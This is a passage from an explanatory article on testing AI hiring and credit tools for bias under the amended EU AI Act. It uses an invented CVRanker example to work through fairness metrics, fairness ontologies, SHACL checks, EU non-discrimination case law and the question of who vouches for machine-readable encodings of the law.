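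The 2024 text of the AI Act contained such a permission in Article 10(5), but only for providers of high-risk systems. The 2026 amendment deleted that paragraph and moved its content to a new Article 4a, with almost the same conditions. The second paragraph of Article 4a extends the permission to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. For example, North Bank may now test its credit-scoring tool for bias itself. The European Union explained that a deployer's actions can also cause bias, and that tools outside the high-risk category can shut people out of public services. The second paragraph permits such tests but does not require them.

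In January 2026, the EU's data protection bodies asked for the processing to remain "strictly necessary", according to the National Law Review. The final text applies that standard to everyone. The permission already applies, more than a year before the duties for Annex III systems take effect, so that providers can prepare.

All six conditions must hold:

| Condition | What software can check | What a person must judge |
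|---|---|---|
| (a) Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do | Whether the file describes an attempt with other data | Whether the attempt was a serious one |
| (b) Limits on re-use, state-of-the-art security, pseudonyms | Whether the data still contain names | Whether the security is state of the art |
| (c) Only authorised people have access | The access log against the list of authorised staff | Whether everyone on the list needs access |
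| (d) No other party receives or accesses the data | Whether the log shows a transfer | Whether anyone bypassed the log |
| (e) Deletion after correction of the bias or at the end of the retention period, whichever comes first | The dates | Whether the provider has really corrected the bias |
| (f) The records explain why the processing was strictly necessary | Whether there is an explanation | Whether it is convincing |

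For condition (a), Acme could write pairs of invented CVs that differ only in the applicant's name and see whether the scores differ. This uses nobody's sensitive data. The test would show that CVRanker reacts to foreign names, but not that it penalises foreign degrees, so Acme might still have a case for using real data.

Conditions (d) and (e) make the record of the test more important. Acme can't pass the applicants' ethnic data to a customer who wants to repeat the test, and once it deletes the data, it can't repeat the test on them either. It can usually keep and share the number of people the tool selected from each group, because these totals don't identify anyone unless a group is very small. If Acme records only "bias test passed", an inspector can't recalculate the result after the data are deleted.

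### A test of 200 applicants

Suppose Acme tests CVRanker on 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B. A panel of recruiters has judged 60 applicants in A and 30 in B to be qualified. In both groups, the tool shortlists 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, shortlisted | 48 | 24 |
| Qualified, rejected | 12 | 6 |
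| Unqualified, shortlisted | 4 | 7 |
| Unqualified, rejected | 36 | 63 |
| **All shortlisted** | **52** | **31** |

A fairness metric is a number that compares how a system treats different groups. One common metric is the selection ratio, which LORIA's *Fairness Metrics* calls disparate impact:

$$\frac{P(\text{shortlisted} \mid B)}{P(\text{shortlisted} \mid A)} = \frac{0.31}{0.52} \approx 0.60$$

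Other metrics compare other shares, and researchers have a name for each kind of equality:

| Share | Group A | Group B | Name if the shares are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of all applicants, those shortlisted | 52% | 31% | Statistical parity |
| Of the qualified, those shortlisted | 80% | 80% | Equal opportunity |
| Of the unqualified, those shortlisted | 10% | 10% | Equalised odds, if equal opportunity also holds |
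| Of those shortlisted, the qualified | 92% | 77% | Predictive parity |

### The Fairness Metrics Ontology and Doc-BiasO

Non-experts find it hard to choose among these metrics, and papers often use different names for the same one, such as statistical parity and demographic parity. *An Ontology for Fairness Metrics* (Franklin, Bhanot and colleagues, 2022) introduces the Fairness Metrics Ontology (FMO) to address this problem. FMO defines notions of fairness, such as equal opportunity, and the metrics that measure how far a model is from meeting them. It also covers the metrics' uses and relationships.

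FMO includes the basic statistics from which each fairness notion follows. As *Fairness Metrics Ontology* (McGuinness, Powers and colleagues, 2022) explains, a reasoner can infer which notions a model satisfies if the provider enters the model's results as RDF. For CVRanker, the reasoner could infer equal opportunity from the two figures of 80%, and then equalised odds by adding the two figures of 10%.

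A reasoner won't necessarily report the fairness notions that CVRanker fails. Under the open-world assumption, if "satisfies predictive parity" is missing, the tool could have failed it or nobody could have entered the figures. Real results are also almost never exactly equal, so somebody has to decide how large a difference still counts as equal.

RPI's *Fairness Metrics Ontology (FMO)* describes a web app, the Fairness Metric Explorer, that lets people search FMO by criteria without writing queries. *An Ontology for Reasoning About Fairness in Regression and Machine Learning* (Franklin, Powers and colleagues, 2023) added metrics for models that predict a number instead of a category. These metrics matter for a tool like CVRanker, which scores applicants before anyone sets the shortlist cutoff. Changing that cutoff can change every figure in the tables above.

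*Towards an Ontology-Driven Approach to Document Bias* presents Doc-BiasO, an ontology for describing biases across a machine-learning pipeline, the steps from collecting data to training and evaluating a model. Earlier ontologies covered fairness metrics or, like AIRO, risks under the AI Act, but none described a pipeline in terms of the biases measured in it.

Knowing the step helps Acme choose a remedy. If the training data contain too few CVs from group B, Acme can collect more. If the bias comes from the managers whose decisions serve as labels, collecting more CVs with the same kind of labels won't help. Acme can use Doc-BiasO to add to an AIRO record what a bias test measured and where.

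The *Fairness Dataset Ontology* by Piva, Fabris and colleagues (2022) describes data sets and builds on DCAT, the catalogue vocabulary that AICat is also based on. ai-unibo's *fairness_ontology* covers notions, metrics, biases and evaluation methods together.

### What to record

The record below uses invented names, which a provider could replace with terms from these ontologies. It omits the entry for group A, which has the same form as the one for group B.

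```
ex:BiasTest7
    rdf:type            ex:BiasTest ;
    ex:testedVersion    ex:CVRanker_v2 ;
    ex:date             "2026-11-20"^^xsd:date ;
    ex:pipelineStage    ex:Evaluation ;
    ex:dataset          ex:TestApplicants2026 ;
    ex:qualifiedMeans   "Two recruiters judged the CV suitable" ;
    ex:hasResult        ex:ResultA , ex:ResultB ;
    ex:errorRateGap     0.00 ;
    ex:selectionRatio   0.60 ;
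    ex:followUp         ex:ReviewOfJobCriteria ;
    ex:responsible      ex:HeadOfTesting .
```

ex:ResultB
    ex:group                   ex:GroupB ;
    ex:qualifiedShortlisted    24 ;
    ex:qualifiedRejected       6 ;
    ex:unqualifiedShortlisted  7 ;
    ex:unqualifiedRejected     63 .
```

The groups can differ in the share of qualified applicants the tool rejects and in the share of unqualified applicants it shortlists. The "error rate gap" is the larger of these two differences.

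The four counts for each group are the most valuable part of the record. Anyone can use these eight numbers to calculate every metric in the tables above, so an equality authority that prefers a different metric from Acme's doesn't need the original data. A SPARQL query can also recalculate the ratio and compare it with the recorded 0.60.

The definition of "qualified" is the entry most open to dispute. Suppose the panel wrongly rejected 20 good applicants in group B because it didn't know the universities they had attended. Group B would then have 50 qualified applicants instead of 30. If CVRanker treats those 20 like the others the panel rejected, it shortlists two of them. In total, it would have shortlisted 26 of the 50, or 52%, compared with 80% in group A. The record would still show equal error rates, because rejecting the other 18 matches the panel's decisions and so isn't counted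 as an error.

### Two shapes, two verdicts

Suppose two people each write a shape to check the record. One thinks a fair tool makes errors at the same rate in both groups, while the other thinks group B's selection rate should be at least 80% of group A's.

```
ex:EqualErrorsShape
    rdf:type        sh:NodeShape ;
    sh:targetClass  ex:BiasTest ;
    sh:property [ sh:path          ex:errorRateGap ;
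                  sh:minCount      1 ;
                  sh:maxInclusive  0.0 ] .

ex:SelectionRatioShape
    rdf:type        sh:NodeShape ;
    sh:targetClass  ex:BiasTest ;
    sh:property [ sh:path          ex:selectionRatio ;
                  sh:minCount      1 ;
                  sh:minInclusive  0.8 ] .
```

CVRanker passes the first shape with a gap of zero and fails the second with a ratio of 0.60. It would also fail a third shape that allowed a difference of at most five percentage points in the share of shortlisted people who are qualified, since the shares are 92% and 77%. The tool and the data are the same each time, so the result depends on the measure and threshold chosen by whoever writes the rule. The 0.8 threshold comes from American hiring guidelines, and CVRanker would have passed the second shape if the limit had been 0.5.

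Both rules have merits. Under equal error rates, a qualified applicant has the same chance of selection in either group, and Acme isn't faulted if fewer people in group B have the skills for the job. But this rule relies completely on the panel's judgement of who is qualified, which the selection ratio doesn't use. If the panel wrongly dismissed those 20 applicants, only the shape that checks the selection ratio raises an alarm.

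A tool that makes no mistakes can also fail the second shape. If the panel was right, a perfect tool would shortlist 60 people from A and 30 from B, giving a ratio of 0.5, which is lower than CVRanker's. A low ratio is therefore a good reason to investigate a tool but not to ban it automatically. Anyone who has to choose a metric needs to know the philosophical and legal ideas behind it more than the syntax of SHACL, and *The Fairness Field Guide* explains those ideas for several popular metrics.

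Both shapes also treat estimates as exact. With 100 applicants in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the selection ratio runs from about 0.42 to 0.84, so CVRanker's true ratio could be above the limit. Its 80% rates are equal in this sample, but the true rates could differ by about 18 percentage points in either direction. With ten times as many applicants and the same percentages, the interval for the ratio would narrow to between 0.53 and 0.67. A better shape would require a minimum sample size or test the interval, and would allow some tolerance instead of requiring a gap of exactly zero.

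### Why the metrics conflict

A cleverer tool wouldn't remove the conflict. Let $p$ be the share of a group that is qualified, $t$ the share of qualified people whom the tool shortlists, and $f$ the share of unqualified people whom it shortlists. The share of the whole group on the shortlist is then

$$s = p\,t + (1-p)\,f$$

If $t$ and $f$ are the same for both groups, subtracting one group from the other gives

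$$s_A - s_B = (p_A - p_B)(t - f)$$

For CVRanker, this is $0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.21$, which matches the difference between 52% and 31%. The difference disappears only if both groups have the same share of qualified people or if the tool shortlists unqualified people at the same rate as qualified ones, which would make it useless. A required ratio of 0.8 is only slightly easier to meet than full equality. If CVRanker kept its error rates equal across the groups and still shortlisted 80% of the qualified applicants, it would have to shortlist at least 38% of the unqualified ones to pass both shapes.

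Predictive parity runs into similar trouble. Let $v$ be the share of shortlisted people who are qualified. Rearranging the definitions gives

$$f = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-v}{v} \cdot t$$

If $t$ and $v$ are equal across the groups but $p$ is not, $f$ must differ, unless the tool never shortlists an unqualified person. Alexandra Chouldechova published this relation in 2017 in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, a study of tools that predict whether offenders will commit another crime.

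Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan had proved a more general theorem for scores in 2016, in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They considered three conditions:

- A score means the same in each group. For instance, of the people with a score of 0.7, about 70% in either group are qualified.
- Qualified people have the same average score in both groups.
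- Unqualified people have the same average score in both groups.

No score can meet all three unless the groups have equal shares of qualified people or the score predicts perfectly, and neither is likely in hiring.

An ontology can define all these notions without contradiction, but rules that require a tool to satisfy several of them at once conflict. If a cautious programmer adds a shape for every metric in FMO, practically every useful tool will fail validation whenever the groups differ, and the error report will look like evidence against the tool.

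### The draft European standard

*Standardised bias?* points out that Article 10 leaves much of the technical detail on bias to the standards bodies. They are addressing it in prEN 18283, which is still a draft. The project page from DIN, the German standards body, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gives a start date of 5 November 2024 and lists a draft dated November 2026. A data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), lists a separate draft, prEN 18284, on the quality and governance of data sets. Neither draft gives a presumption of conformity.

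According to DIN, prEN 18283 defines concepts, measures and requirements for assessing and treating bias in data and in the design of the algorithm. The scope includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". That wording is worrying unless the rest of the standard qualifies it. Acme could specify that it wants equal error rates, and the selection ratio of 0.60 would then not count as unwanted bias. But Article 10 refers to discrimination prohibited under EU law, whatever the provider wants.

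The standard could name metrics and thresholds, or it could require each provider to justify its own. Naming them would make shapes easier to write, but it would apply one idea of fairness to hiring, exams and medical devices. Requiring justification seems more likely, since the Commission's Joint Research Centre expects standards to treat accuracy thresholds that way.

Providers can already use older documents for methods of measuring and treating bias. CEN/CENELEC's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24027:2023* (2023) describes ways to measure it at every stage of a system's life, and ISO/IEC TS 12791 covers treatment. Guidance on using sensitive data may take longer. In *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, Davenport, who convenes the working group responsible for prEN 18283, marked the old Article 10(5) as not currently being standardised.

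### Checks that don't choose a metric

Much of the record can be checked without taking sides between the two shapes. Software can check the following:

- That a test took place. There is a dated test of the version now on sale.
- The groups. If the risk file mentions a danger to people with foreign degrees, at least one test compares them with other applicants.
- The data. The record identifies the data set and its origin, and no applicant in it also appears in the training data.
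- The metric. The record links to a definition and contains a reason for the choice.
- The result. The counts add up, the metric follows from them, and the groups are large enough by a standard that somebody has set.
- The follow-up. If the result is outside the provider's own limit, the record names a measure, a person responsible and a later test.

Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* proposes yes-or-no checks of this kind, such as whether a system's documentation includes its accuracy, error rates and limits. A "yes" can leave out important information. CVRanker agrees with the panel on 84% of applicants in group A and 87% in group B. If Acme reported only accuracy, it could truthfully present the tool as slightly better for group B, even though the tool shortlists far fewer people from that group.

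Dates offer some protection against this. Article 9 requires providers to set their metrics in advance, so software can use the recorded dates to check whether Acme chose its metric before the test. If Acme chose equal error rates the day after it saw a selection ratio of 0.60, an inspector should ask why. Acme could still have run an earlier test and left it out of the file, so the inspector should also ask for the testing team's logs.

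## Why can a machine-readable check not settle whether a system discriminates?

Suppose Acme has recorded its bias test perfectly, and CVRanker passes the shape that requires equal error rates. A rejected applicant from group B then sues North Bank, which used the tool. The judge will decide the case by applying EU equality law, which is decades older than the AI Act, not by running the shape.

That law consists mainly of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and four directives on equal treatment, which member states turn into national law and may go beyond. Data can help the judge at every step, but somebody has to make a judgement at every step too:

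| Step | What data can supply | What a person must judge |
|---|---|---|
| Protected ground and field | The sector, and the grounds protected there | Whether a trait counts as, say, ethnic origin |
| Direct or indirect discrimination | The inputs the system uses | Whether an input is inseparable from a protected ground |
| Comparison group | Figures for any group in the data | Which people are in a comparable situation |
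| Particular disadvantage | Rates, ratios and margins of error | Whether the difference is large enough to matter |
| Justification | Accuracy, and results of alternatives | Whether the aim is legitimate and the means are suitable and necessary |

### From the protected ground to the justification

The easiest question to encode is whether the law covers a case. At work, the directives protect people from discrimination based on racial or ethnic origin, sex, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. For goods and services, they cover only racial or ethnic origin and sex, as Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2023) explain in *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law*. If North Bank's hiring and credit-scoring tools both mark down people over 50, the directives may therefore apply only to the hiring tool. Article 21 of the Charter has a longer, open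 list of grounds, but it mainly binds public bodies.

*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020) notes that some member states protect Scientology as a religion and others don't. A lookup table with a version for each country could hold most differences of this kind.

Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably on a protected ground. It requires no intent, and the law allows only narrow exceptions. Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless whoever applies the rule can justify it. For example, the Court of Justice treated a minimum height of 1.70 metres for police recruits as indirect discrimination because it shuts out most women. But the Court treated the rejection of pregnant women as direct sex discrimination, because pregnancy is inseparable from sex.

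An experimental recruitment tool at Amazon penalised CVs that mentioned a women's chess team. If CVRanker did the same, a list of its inputs would show the phrase but not whether the phrase is inseparable from sex, and North Bank's main defence depends on whether it is.

A recent Danish case shows that this difficulty remains even when the criterion is precise. Denmark's law on public housing singles out poor neighbourhoods where "immigrants from non-Western countries and their descendants" have exceeded 50% of residents for five years. Landlords there must reduce the share of public family housing, and some tenants may lose their homes. The law defines "immigrant" and "descendant" and sets a threshold and a period, so a programmer could easily write the criterion as a SHACL shape.

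In February 2025, Tamara Ćapeta, an adviser to the Court, considered the law directly discriminatory, according to the CJEU's *Opinion of the Advocate General in the case C-417/23* (2025). The Court ruled in December and left the question open. According to the CJEU's press release on the ruling, *Prohibition of discrimination* (2025), the Danish court must decide whether the criterion is actually based on ethnic origin. If it is not, the Danish court must examine whether the law discriminates indirectly and, if so, whether Denmark can justify it. The Danish court may also consider the documents that lawmakers wrote while preparing the law, which no data set on the neighbourhoods would contain.

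The case went back to Denmark's Eastern High Court (The Brussels Times, *Forced integration of migrants in Denmark can be discrimination, European court rules*, 2025). *When Context Disappears* (Atalay, 2026), a critique of the ruling, appeared within three weeks.

The choice of comparison group can determine whether a check finds a disparity. CVRanker shortlisted 52% of all applicants in group A and 31% in group B, but 80% of the qualified applicants in each group. The applicant's lawyer will want to compare all applicants, while the bank's lawyer will want to compare only the qualified ones. Someone might also argue for including everyone who saw the advertisement.

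Courts decide which population's figures to use by looking at where the disputed rule applies. The Court of Justice rejected figures on part-time workers in Berlin because the rule applied to the whole of Germany. In another case, figures for Bavaria were the right ones because the rule applied only to Bavarian civil servants. Where a rule applies is much harder to determine when the rule is software that employers use in twenty countries.

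If the applicant shows a particular disadvantage, the bank can still justify it if the bank has a legitimate aim, such as finding people who can do the job, and the means are suitable and necessary. If a less discriminatory method would achieve the same aim, the bank has to use it.

The Dutch tax authority's model for finding fraud in childcare benefits used Dutch citizenship as a risk factor. The country's data protection authority called this discriminatory and pointed out that the tax authority could have tested for lawful residence, which determined eligibility.

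### Case law without a threshold

A programmer who wants a legal limit to put into a shape will not find one in EU case law. Wachter and colleagues collected the figures that appear in the rulings, and these are some of them:

| Case | Figure | View of the disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| *Seymour-Smith* | 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met a condition of two years' employment | Apparently not considerable |
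| *Nolte*, an adviser's opinion | Women were 60% of those affected | Probably far from sufficient |
| *Moreno* | Women were 80% of those affected | Sufficient |
| *Gerster* | Women were 87% of those affected | Sufficient |

The figures don't support a single limit between 60% and 80%, because they measure different things. *Seymour-Smith* compares the success rates of men and women. The other figures are women's share of the people a rule harms, which depends on the group's size. Sikhs make up about 2% of bearded men in Britain, so they would never be a majority of those harmed by a ban on beards, even though the ban would affect practising Sikhs far more than other men.

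The rates in *Seymour-Smith* can be read as showing a small gap or a larger one. Women met the condition at 89% of the men's rate, but they were 38% more likely to fail it, since 31.1% of women failed compared with 22.6% of men.

The required size of the gap can also depend on how long it has lasted and what caused it, and a selection ratio shows neither. In *Seymour-Smith*, the Court said that a smaller difference could be enough if it had persisted for a long time. In *YS v NK*, which concerned a cut to large pensions in Austria, an adviser to the Court gave little weight to the fact that the cut mostly affected men, because men had earned more in the first place.

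Not every case needs statistics. An employer who announced that he would not hire immigrants lost his case, and no one had to count rejected applicants. When statistics matter, national courts assess them. In a case about Spanish part-time workers' pensions, the CJEU (2019) told the Spanish court to decide whether the figures were "valid, representative and significant".

### Two arguments against automated fairness

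Wachter and colleagues conclude from such cases that fairness under EU law can't be automated. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Software that detects discrimination on a large scale seems to need clear rules or numerical thresholds.
2. EU equality law provides very few. Judges choose the groups, the evidence and the size of the disadvantage case by case.
3. This flexibility is deliberate, and only courts, legislators and regulators have the democratic legitimacy to make these choices.
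4. Nobody can therefore automate fairness in a way that respects the law, and arguably nobody should.

A language model can now read the facts of a case and the earlier rulings and give a reasoned opinion without a threshold, so the claim that automation needs clear rules is harder to defend than it was in 2020. The claim is still true of SHACL shapes and SPARQL queries, which need a written condition.

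The claim about the case law is well documented, but it describes a legal choice that legislators could change. American agencies published a four-fifths guideline for hiring in 1978, and the EU could set a similar threshold. Software could then apply it, but the law could no longer treat a small, lasting disadvantage for a minority more seriously than a larger, accidental one. Wachter and colleagues defend the law's flexibility as intentional and useful, but they also warn that it can let would-be discriminators pick the metric that suits them.

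The part of the argument about legitimacy is the most durable, because even if a model predicted judges' decisions perfectly, a software company would have no authority to decide an applicant's case. But this rules out only a final verdict by software. Acme has to choose a way to test CVRanker long before a judge sees it, so it cannot wait for a ruling.

Wachter and colleagues want systems to produce evidence automatically and to serve as an "early warning system" for companies, regulators and courts. The title of their article is therefore broader than its conclusion, which allows plenty of automated measurement.

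Weerts and colleagues argue that "treat equals equally" has no content until someone decides who is equal and in what respect, and that each fairness metric relies on an unstated answer. Requiring equal selection rates assumes that recorded qualifications shouldn't justify a difference, perhaps because the records are biased, while requiring equal error rates assumes that they can justify one. The Court of Justice doesn't give a consistent answer, so Weerts and colleagues reject the idea that one metric or threshold could establish compliance. They argue that the law is "not a decision tree", because it changes, uses open terms and depends on reasoning about the whole case.

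Two of these points are weaker than they look. Programmers can update an encoding when the law changes, and rule languages with priorities can handle exceptions to exceptions. The structure of indirect discrimination even fits on one line, where $g$ is the protected group and $c$ the comparison group:

$$\text{Unlawful} = \text{Covered} \wedge \text{Disadvantaged}(g,c) \wedge \neg\,\text{Justified}$$

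A program can combine the three answers correctly, but someone has to interpret the terms to supply those answers, and reasonable lawyers will disagree about at least two of them.

Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights*, try to make that disagreement more orderly. They combine rules that new facts can override with a method for weighing conflicting rights. A program built this way could show which argument defeats which, and what would follow if a judge gave one right more weight. They leave the formal model and the algorithms to future work, so the approach can't be tested yet.

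Weerts and colleagues also show that trying to pass a check can break the law. If Acme wants CVRanker to reach a selection ratio of 0.8, it could keep group B's 31 shortlisted applicants and cut group A's from 52 to 38. The ratio rises to 0.82 and CVRanker passes the check, but nobody in group B has gained anything. The Court of Justice has held that the remedy for discrimination is to give the disadvantaged group what the favoured group has. Acme could instead set a lower cutoff for group B, but the Court has accepted only flexible quotas, not automatic ones. A program that adjusts cutoffs until the system passes would therefore need a lawyer's approval before use.

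### What the AI Act adds to equality law

The AI Act's bias duties refer to discrimination that EU law prohibits, but they don't define it. According to *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026), meeting these duties does not ensure non-discriminatory decisions, and even after the 2026 amendment, the choice of fairness metric still depends on how equality law is interpreted.

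Meding (2025), in *It's complicated*, describes the Act's rules for high-risk systems as product safety law, aimed mostly at providers and the data that go into a system. Equality law protects individuals from discriminatory outputs. Meding concludes that equality law probably still governs the outputs of most high-risk systems, because the Act's only direct rule on biased outputs concerns systems that keep learning after they are sold.

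This contrast is slightly overstated. Meding's article mentions that the technical documentation must include metrics for potentially discriminatory impacts. A provider can hardly calculate these without looking at the system's outputs, but the Act sets no value they must reach.

A company can therefore comply with one law and break the other. Acme may have examined its data, documented its tests and followed every applicable standard, but if North Bank uses CVRanker to require a degree for a job that doesn't need one, the bank may be discriminating with a compliant product. Conversely, a provider that never examined its data would breach Article 10 even if its tool had caused no unlawful discrimination.

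Following a harmonised standard creates a presumption of conformity with the AI Act but not with the equality directives, so a future standard on bias wouldn't bind the judge in the applicant's case. Meding warns that standards on algorithmic fairness can create a "false sense of safety".

*An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) favors quantified fairness criteria because vague rules could allow systems to perpetuate existing biases. This is a fair concern, since a provider with no target can always claim that whatever it did was enough. A numerical target would make the Act easier to enforce, but it would not settle the applicant's case unless legislators also changed the directives. Companies would also have a strong incentive to stop testing once they reached the target.

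Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025), in *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act*, advise the Irish government that experience of testing products for conformity with fundamental rights is "extremely rare". The ADAPT Centre developed AIRO, and Golpayegani and Pandit are among the document's contributors.

### Missing traits, combined grounds and harm in use

Bias tests need data on protected traits, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes a possible conflict between equality law and data protection law over that data. Article 4a of the AI Act eases the conflict, but applicants can still decline to state their ethnic origin or sexual orientation.

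A check that substitutes country of birth for ethnic origin may measure the wrong thing. Many employers know where their applicants were born, and a query can easily compare those groups. But in the Danish ruling, the CJEU said that neither nationality nor country of birth is enough to establish that someone belongs to an ethnic group. Ethnic origin also depends on factors such as language, religion, traditions and background. If North Bank finds equal results for applicants born in Denmark and abroad, it has learned little about how the system treats Danish-born applicants with Turkish names.

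People can also face a disadvantage on several grounds at once. The following invented figures show how separate checks on sex and ethnic group can miss it:

| Group | Applicants | Shortlisted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority men | 80 | 40 | 50% |
| Majority women | 80 | 40 | 50% |
| Minority men | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| Minority women | 20 | 6 | 30% |

The rate is 46% for all women and 52% for all men, a ratio of 0.88. It is 45% for the minority and 50% for the majority, a ratio of 0.90. Both ratios are above a limit of 0.8, although the rate for minority women is half the rate for minority men.

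Software can easily find the gap for minority women if the data include both traits, though with 20 people per group the result is uncertain. A court might not remedy the gap, even if it is unjust. In *Parris*, a man's partner could receive a survivor's pension only if the two had formed a civil partnership before the man turned 60, but the law did not allow same-sex civil partnerships until after that birthday. The Court of Justice held that the rule could not discriminate on the combined grounds of age and sexual orientation if it did not discriminate on either ground alone. Meding considers it an open question how far the Court recognises combined discrimination today.

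Some harm arises only when people use the system. CVRanker may score two groups equally, while North Bank's recruiters trust its low scores for one group and overrule them for the other. Acme's test data would not show this. Weerts and colleagues add that accuracy in a test may not carry over to new circumstances, and Meding doubts that fairness tests by the provider alone can cover every use. To detect such harm, somebody has to compare the recruiters' final decisions, which are in the bank's files, not Acme's.

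*Co-designing for Compliance* (2026) looks at using multi-party computation to monitor hiring tools after their sale. This technique lets several organisations calculate a joint result without showing each other their data. It could help when Acme holds the scores, the bank holds the decisions and neither should see the applicants' ethnic data. The result would still be a metric, and *Co-designing for Compliance* notes that a court may find a system discriminatory even if it scores as fair on a metric, and that a disadvantage may be lawful if the employer can justify it.

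### Statistics and the burden of proof

Statistics can still be important evidence in court, because an applicant only has to show enough to make discrimination plausible. The employer must then disprove discrimination or justify the disadvantage.

In the *Danfoss* case of 1989, a Danish employer had a pay system that nobody outside management could understand. The Court of Justice ruled that if women in such a system earn less on average than men, across a relatively large number of employees, the employer must prove that its practice is not discriminatory. The ruling set no minimum pay gap, and it made secrecy risky because an employer with an opaque system can't wait for the employee to explain how it works.

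A discrimination complaint doesn't always need evidence about the particular product. In 2022 a Dutch student complained that the face recognition check in her university's exam software often failed, apparently because of her dark skin. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights held in an interim judgment that her experience, together with research on other face recognition systems, was enough to shift the burden of proof to the university. A university that used Proctify could respond much better if its logs showed how often the check failed, for whom and under what conditions.

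An automated check suits this stage because a failed check only has to prompt an investigation. If North Bank's software reports a ratio of 0.60, the bank can look for an explanation before an applicant's lawyer asks for one.

### Conditional demographic disparity

Wachter and colleagues propose a common measure for such evidence, conditional demographic disparity (CDD). It compares a protected group's share of the people who got the benefit with its share of those who didn't, among people who are alike in some relevant respect $R$. If $A_R$ is the group's share of the successful and $D_R$ its share of the unsuccessful, there is a disparity when

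$$D_R > A_R$$

The classic example is admission to graduate school at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of men and 35% of women, which looked like bias against women. But women had applied more often to departments that rejected most people of either sex. Wachter and colleagues show the effect with data from six departments:

| Comparison | Women among the admitted | Women among the rejected |
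|---|---|---|
| All applicants together | 32% | 46% |
| Average within departments | 42% | 40% |

Within departments, women did slightly better than men. The measure therefore separates differences in how departments treated applicants from differences in where people applied. It also fits the Court of Justice's statement in *Seymour-Smith* that the best approach is to look at both those who meet a condition and those who don't.

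Somebody has to choose $R$, however, and CVRanker shows how much depends on that choice:

| Comparison | Group B among the shortlisted | Group B among the rejected |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 37% | 59% |
| Qualified applicants | 33% | 33% |
| Unqualified applicants | 64% | 64% |

The disparity is large among all applicants but disappears once the comparison accounts for whom the recruiters judged qualified. If those judgments were biased, accounting for them hides the bias. Accounting for department raises a similar question, since a university might give less money to the subjects that women prefer.

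Wachter and colleagues leave the choice of conditions and any threshold to the courts, and don't present CDD as a test of legality. They warn that searching every possible condition will turn up disparities by chance. CDD is a sensible place to start because both sides can argue about the same table. But it needs data on protected traits, so it doesn't help where those data are missing.

### Recording the disputed choices

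A structured record can at least show who made these choices and why. For the bank's use of CVRanker, it might look like this, with invented names:

```
ex:DisparityReview3
    rdf:type             ex:DisparityReview ;
    ex:ground            ex:EthnicOrigin ;
    ex:field             ex:Employment ;
    ex:comparedAmong     ex:AllApplicants , ex:QualifiedApplicants ;
    ex:claimedAim        "Shortlist people who can do the job" ;
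    ex:alternativeTried  ex:SkillsTestInsteadOfDegree ;
    ex:decidedBy         ex:HeadOfRecruitment ;
    ex:outcome           ex:ReferredToLawyer .
```

A SHACL shape could require every entry here, including at least one alternative. An equality authority could then search for employers that compared only qualified applicants, or that never tried a different method. These searches are useful because, as *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) points out, indirect discrimination can stay hidden from both the organisation and the victim. For example, an applicant knows she was rejected but can't see how the other 199 applicants scored.

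A busy manager may read "no violations" as "legal". Software gives the same message whether it has checked a date or a fairness metric, and the manager has good reason to welcome it. Meding describes "fairness hacking", in which people choose the metric that makes their system look fair. Even without such intent, a manager can be misled if the vendor chose the metric and the bank sees only that the system passed.

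The checks still seem worth running. Without them, a disparity like CVRanker's could go unnoticed for years, and a false alarm usually takes up only a few hours of someone's time. But a failed check deserves more trust than a passed one, because a failure identifies a particular difference that someone can investigate, while a pass covers only the groups, the comparison and the period that someone thought to test.

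Developers can reduce the risk by leaving out of the vocabulary any term that declares a tool compliant with equality law. A provider could otherwise make that declaration in a single triple, as Proctify's data do for the GDPR. Without such a term, the software would report something like "selection ratio of at least 0.8 between men and women, all applicants, CVRanker version 2, November 2026", and a manager who wanted to call the tool non-discriminatory would have to write and sign that statement herself.

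## Who vouches for an encoding, and what happens when the law changes?

A programmer who turns the Act into a shape has to decide what the Act means. A provider that uses the shape to clear a product for sale needs to know who interpreted the Act, who checked the interpretation and which version of the Act they used.

### Authors and reviewers

Four researchers at the ADAPT Centre present AIRO and VAIR in a 2026 article. AIRO borrows 10 of its 56 classes from other vocabularies. Golpayegani and colleagues trace the definitions of another 19 to official documents, mostly from ISO; only five of these definitions come from the Act. The group presumably wrote the definitions of the remaining 27 itself, as it did for risk.

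The main outside review came from the Data Privacy Vocabularies and Controls Community Group (DPVCG), the W3C group that maintains DPV. Before adding the concepts from AIRO and VAIR, its members had to accept them and agree that they belonged in DPV. Anyone can join the group or report an error, and the group publishes release candidates for public comment. According to DPVCG's *Releases*, twelve members and five other people contributed to version 2.2, which had 9,590 concepts.

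The reviewers and the authors overlap, however. Golpayegani is the only listed author of DPV's AI Act extension and one of its two editors, and three of its five contributors work at Trinity College Dublin. Some mistakes got through review. The definition of the risk level for Annex III systems cites Article 6(1) instead of Article 6(2), and two terms have a modification date in July 2027, although the document is dated February 2026. Neither mistake does much harm, but anyone checking the definitions line by line against the Act would have noticed the first.

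The extension also includes a term for compliance with the whole Act:

```
ex:CVRanker  dpv:hasLawfulness  eu-aiact:AIActCompliant .
```

Anyone, including Acme, can publish this triple about Acme's product. The extension doesn't define what a system must do to qualify for the label. A careful reader would want to know who made the statement, when, and on what evidence.

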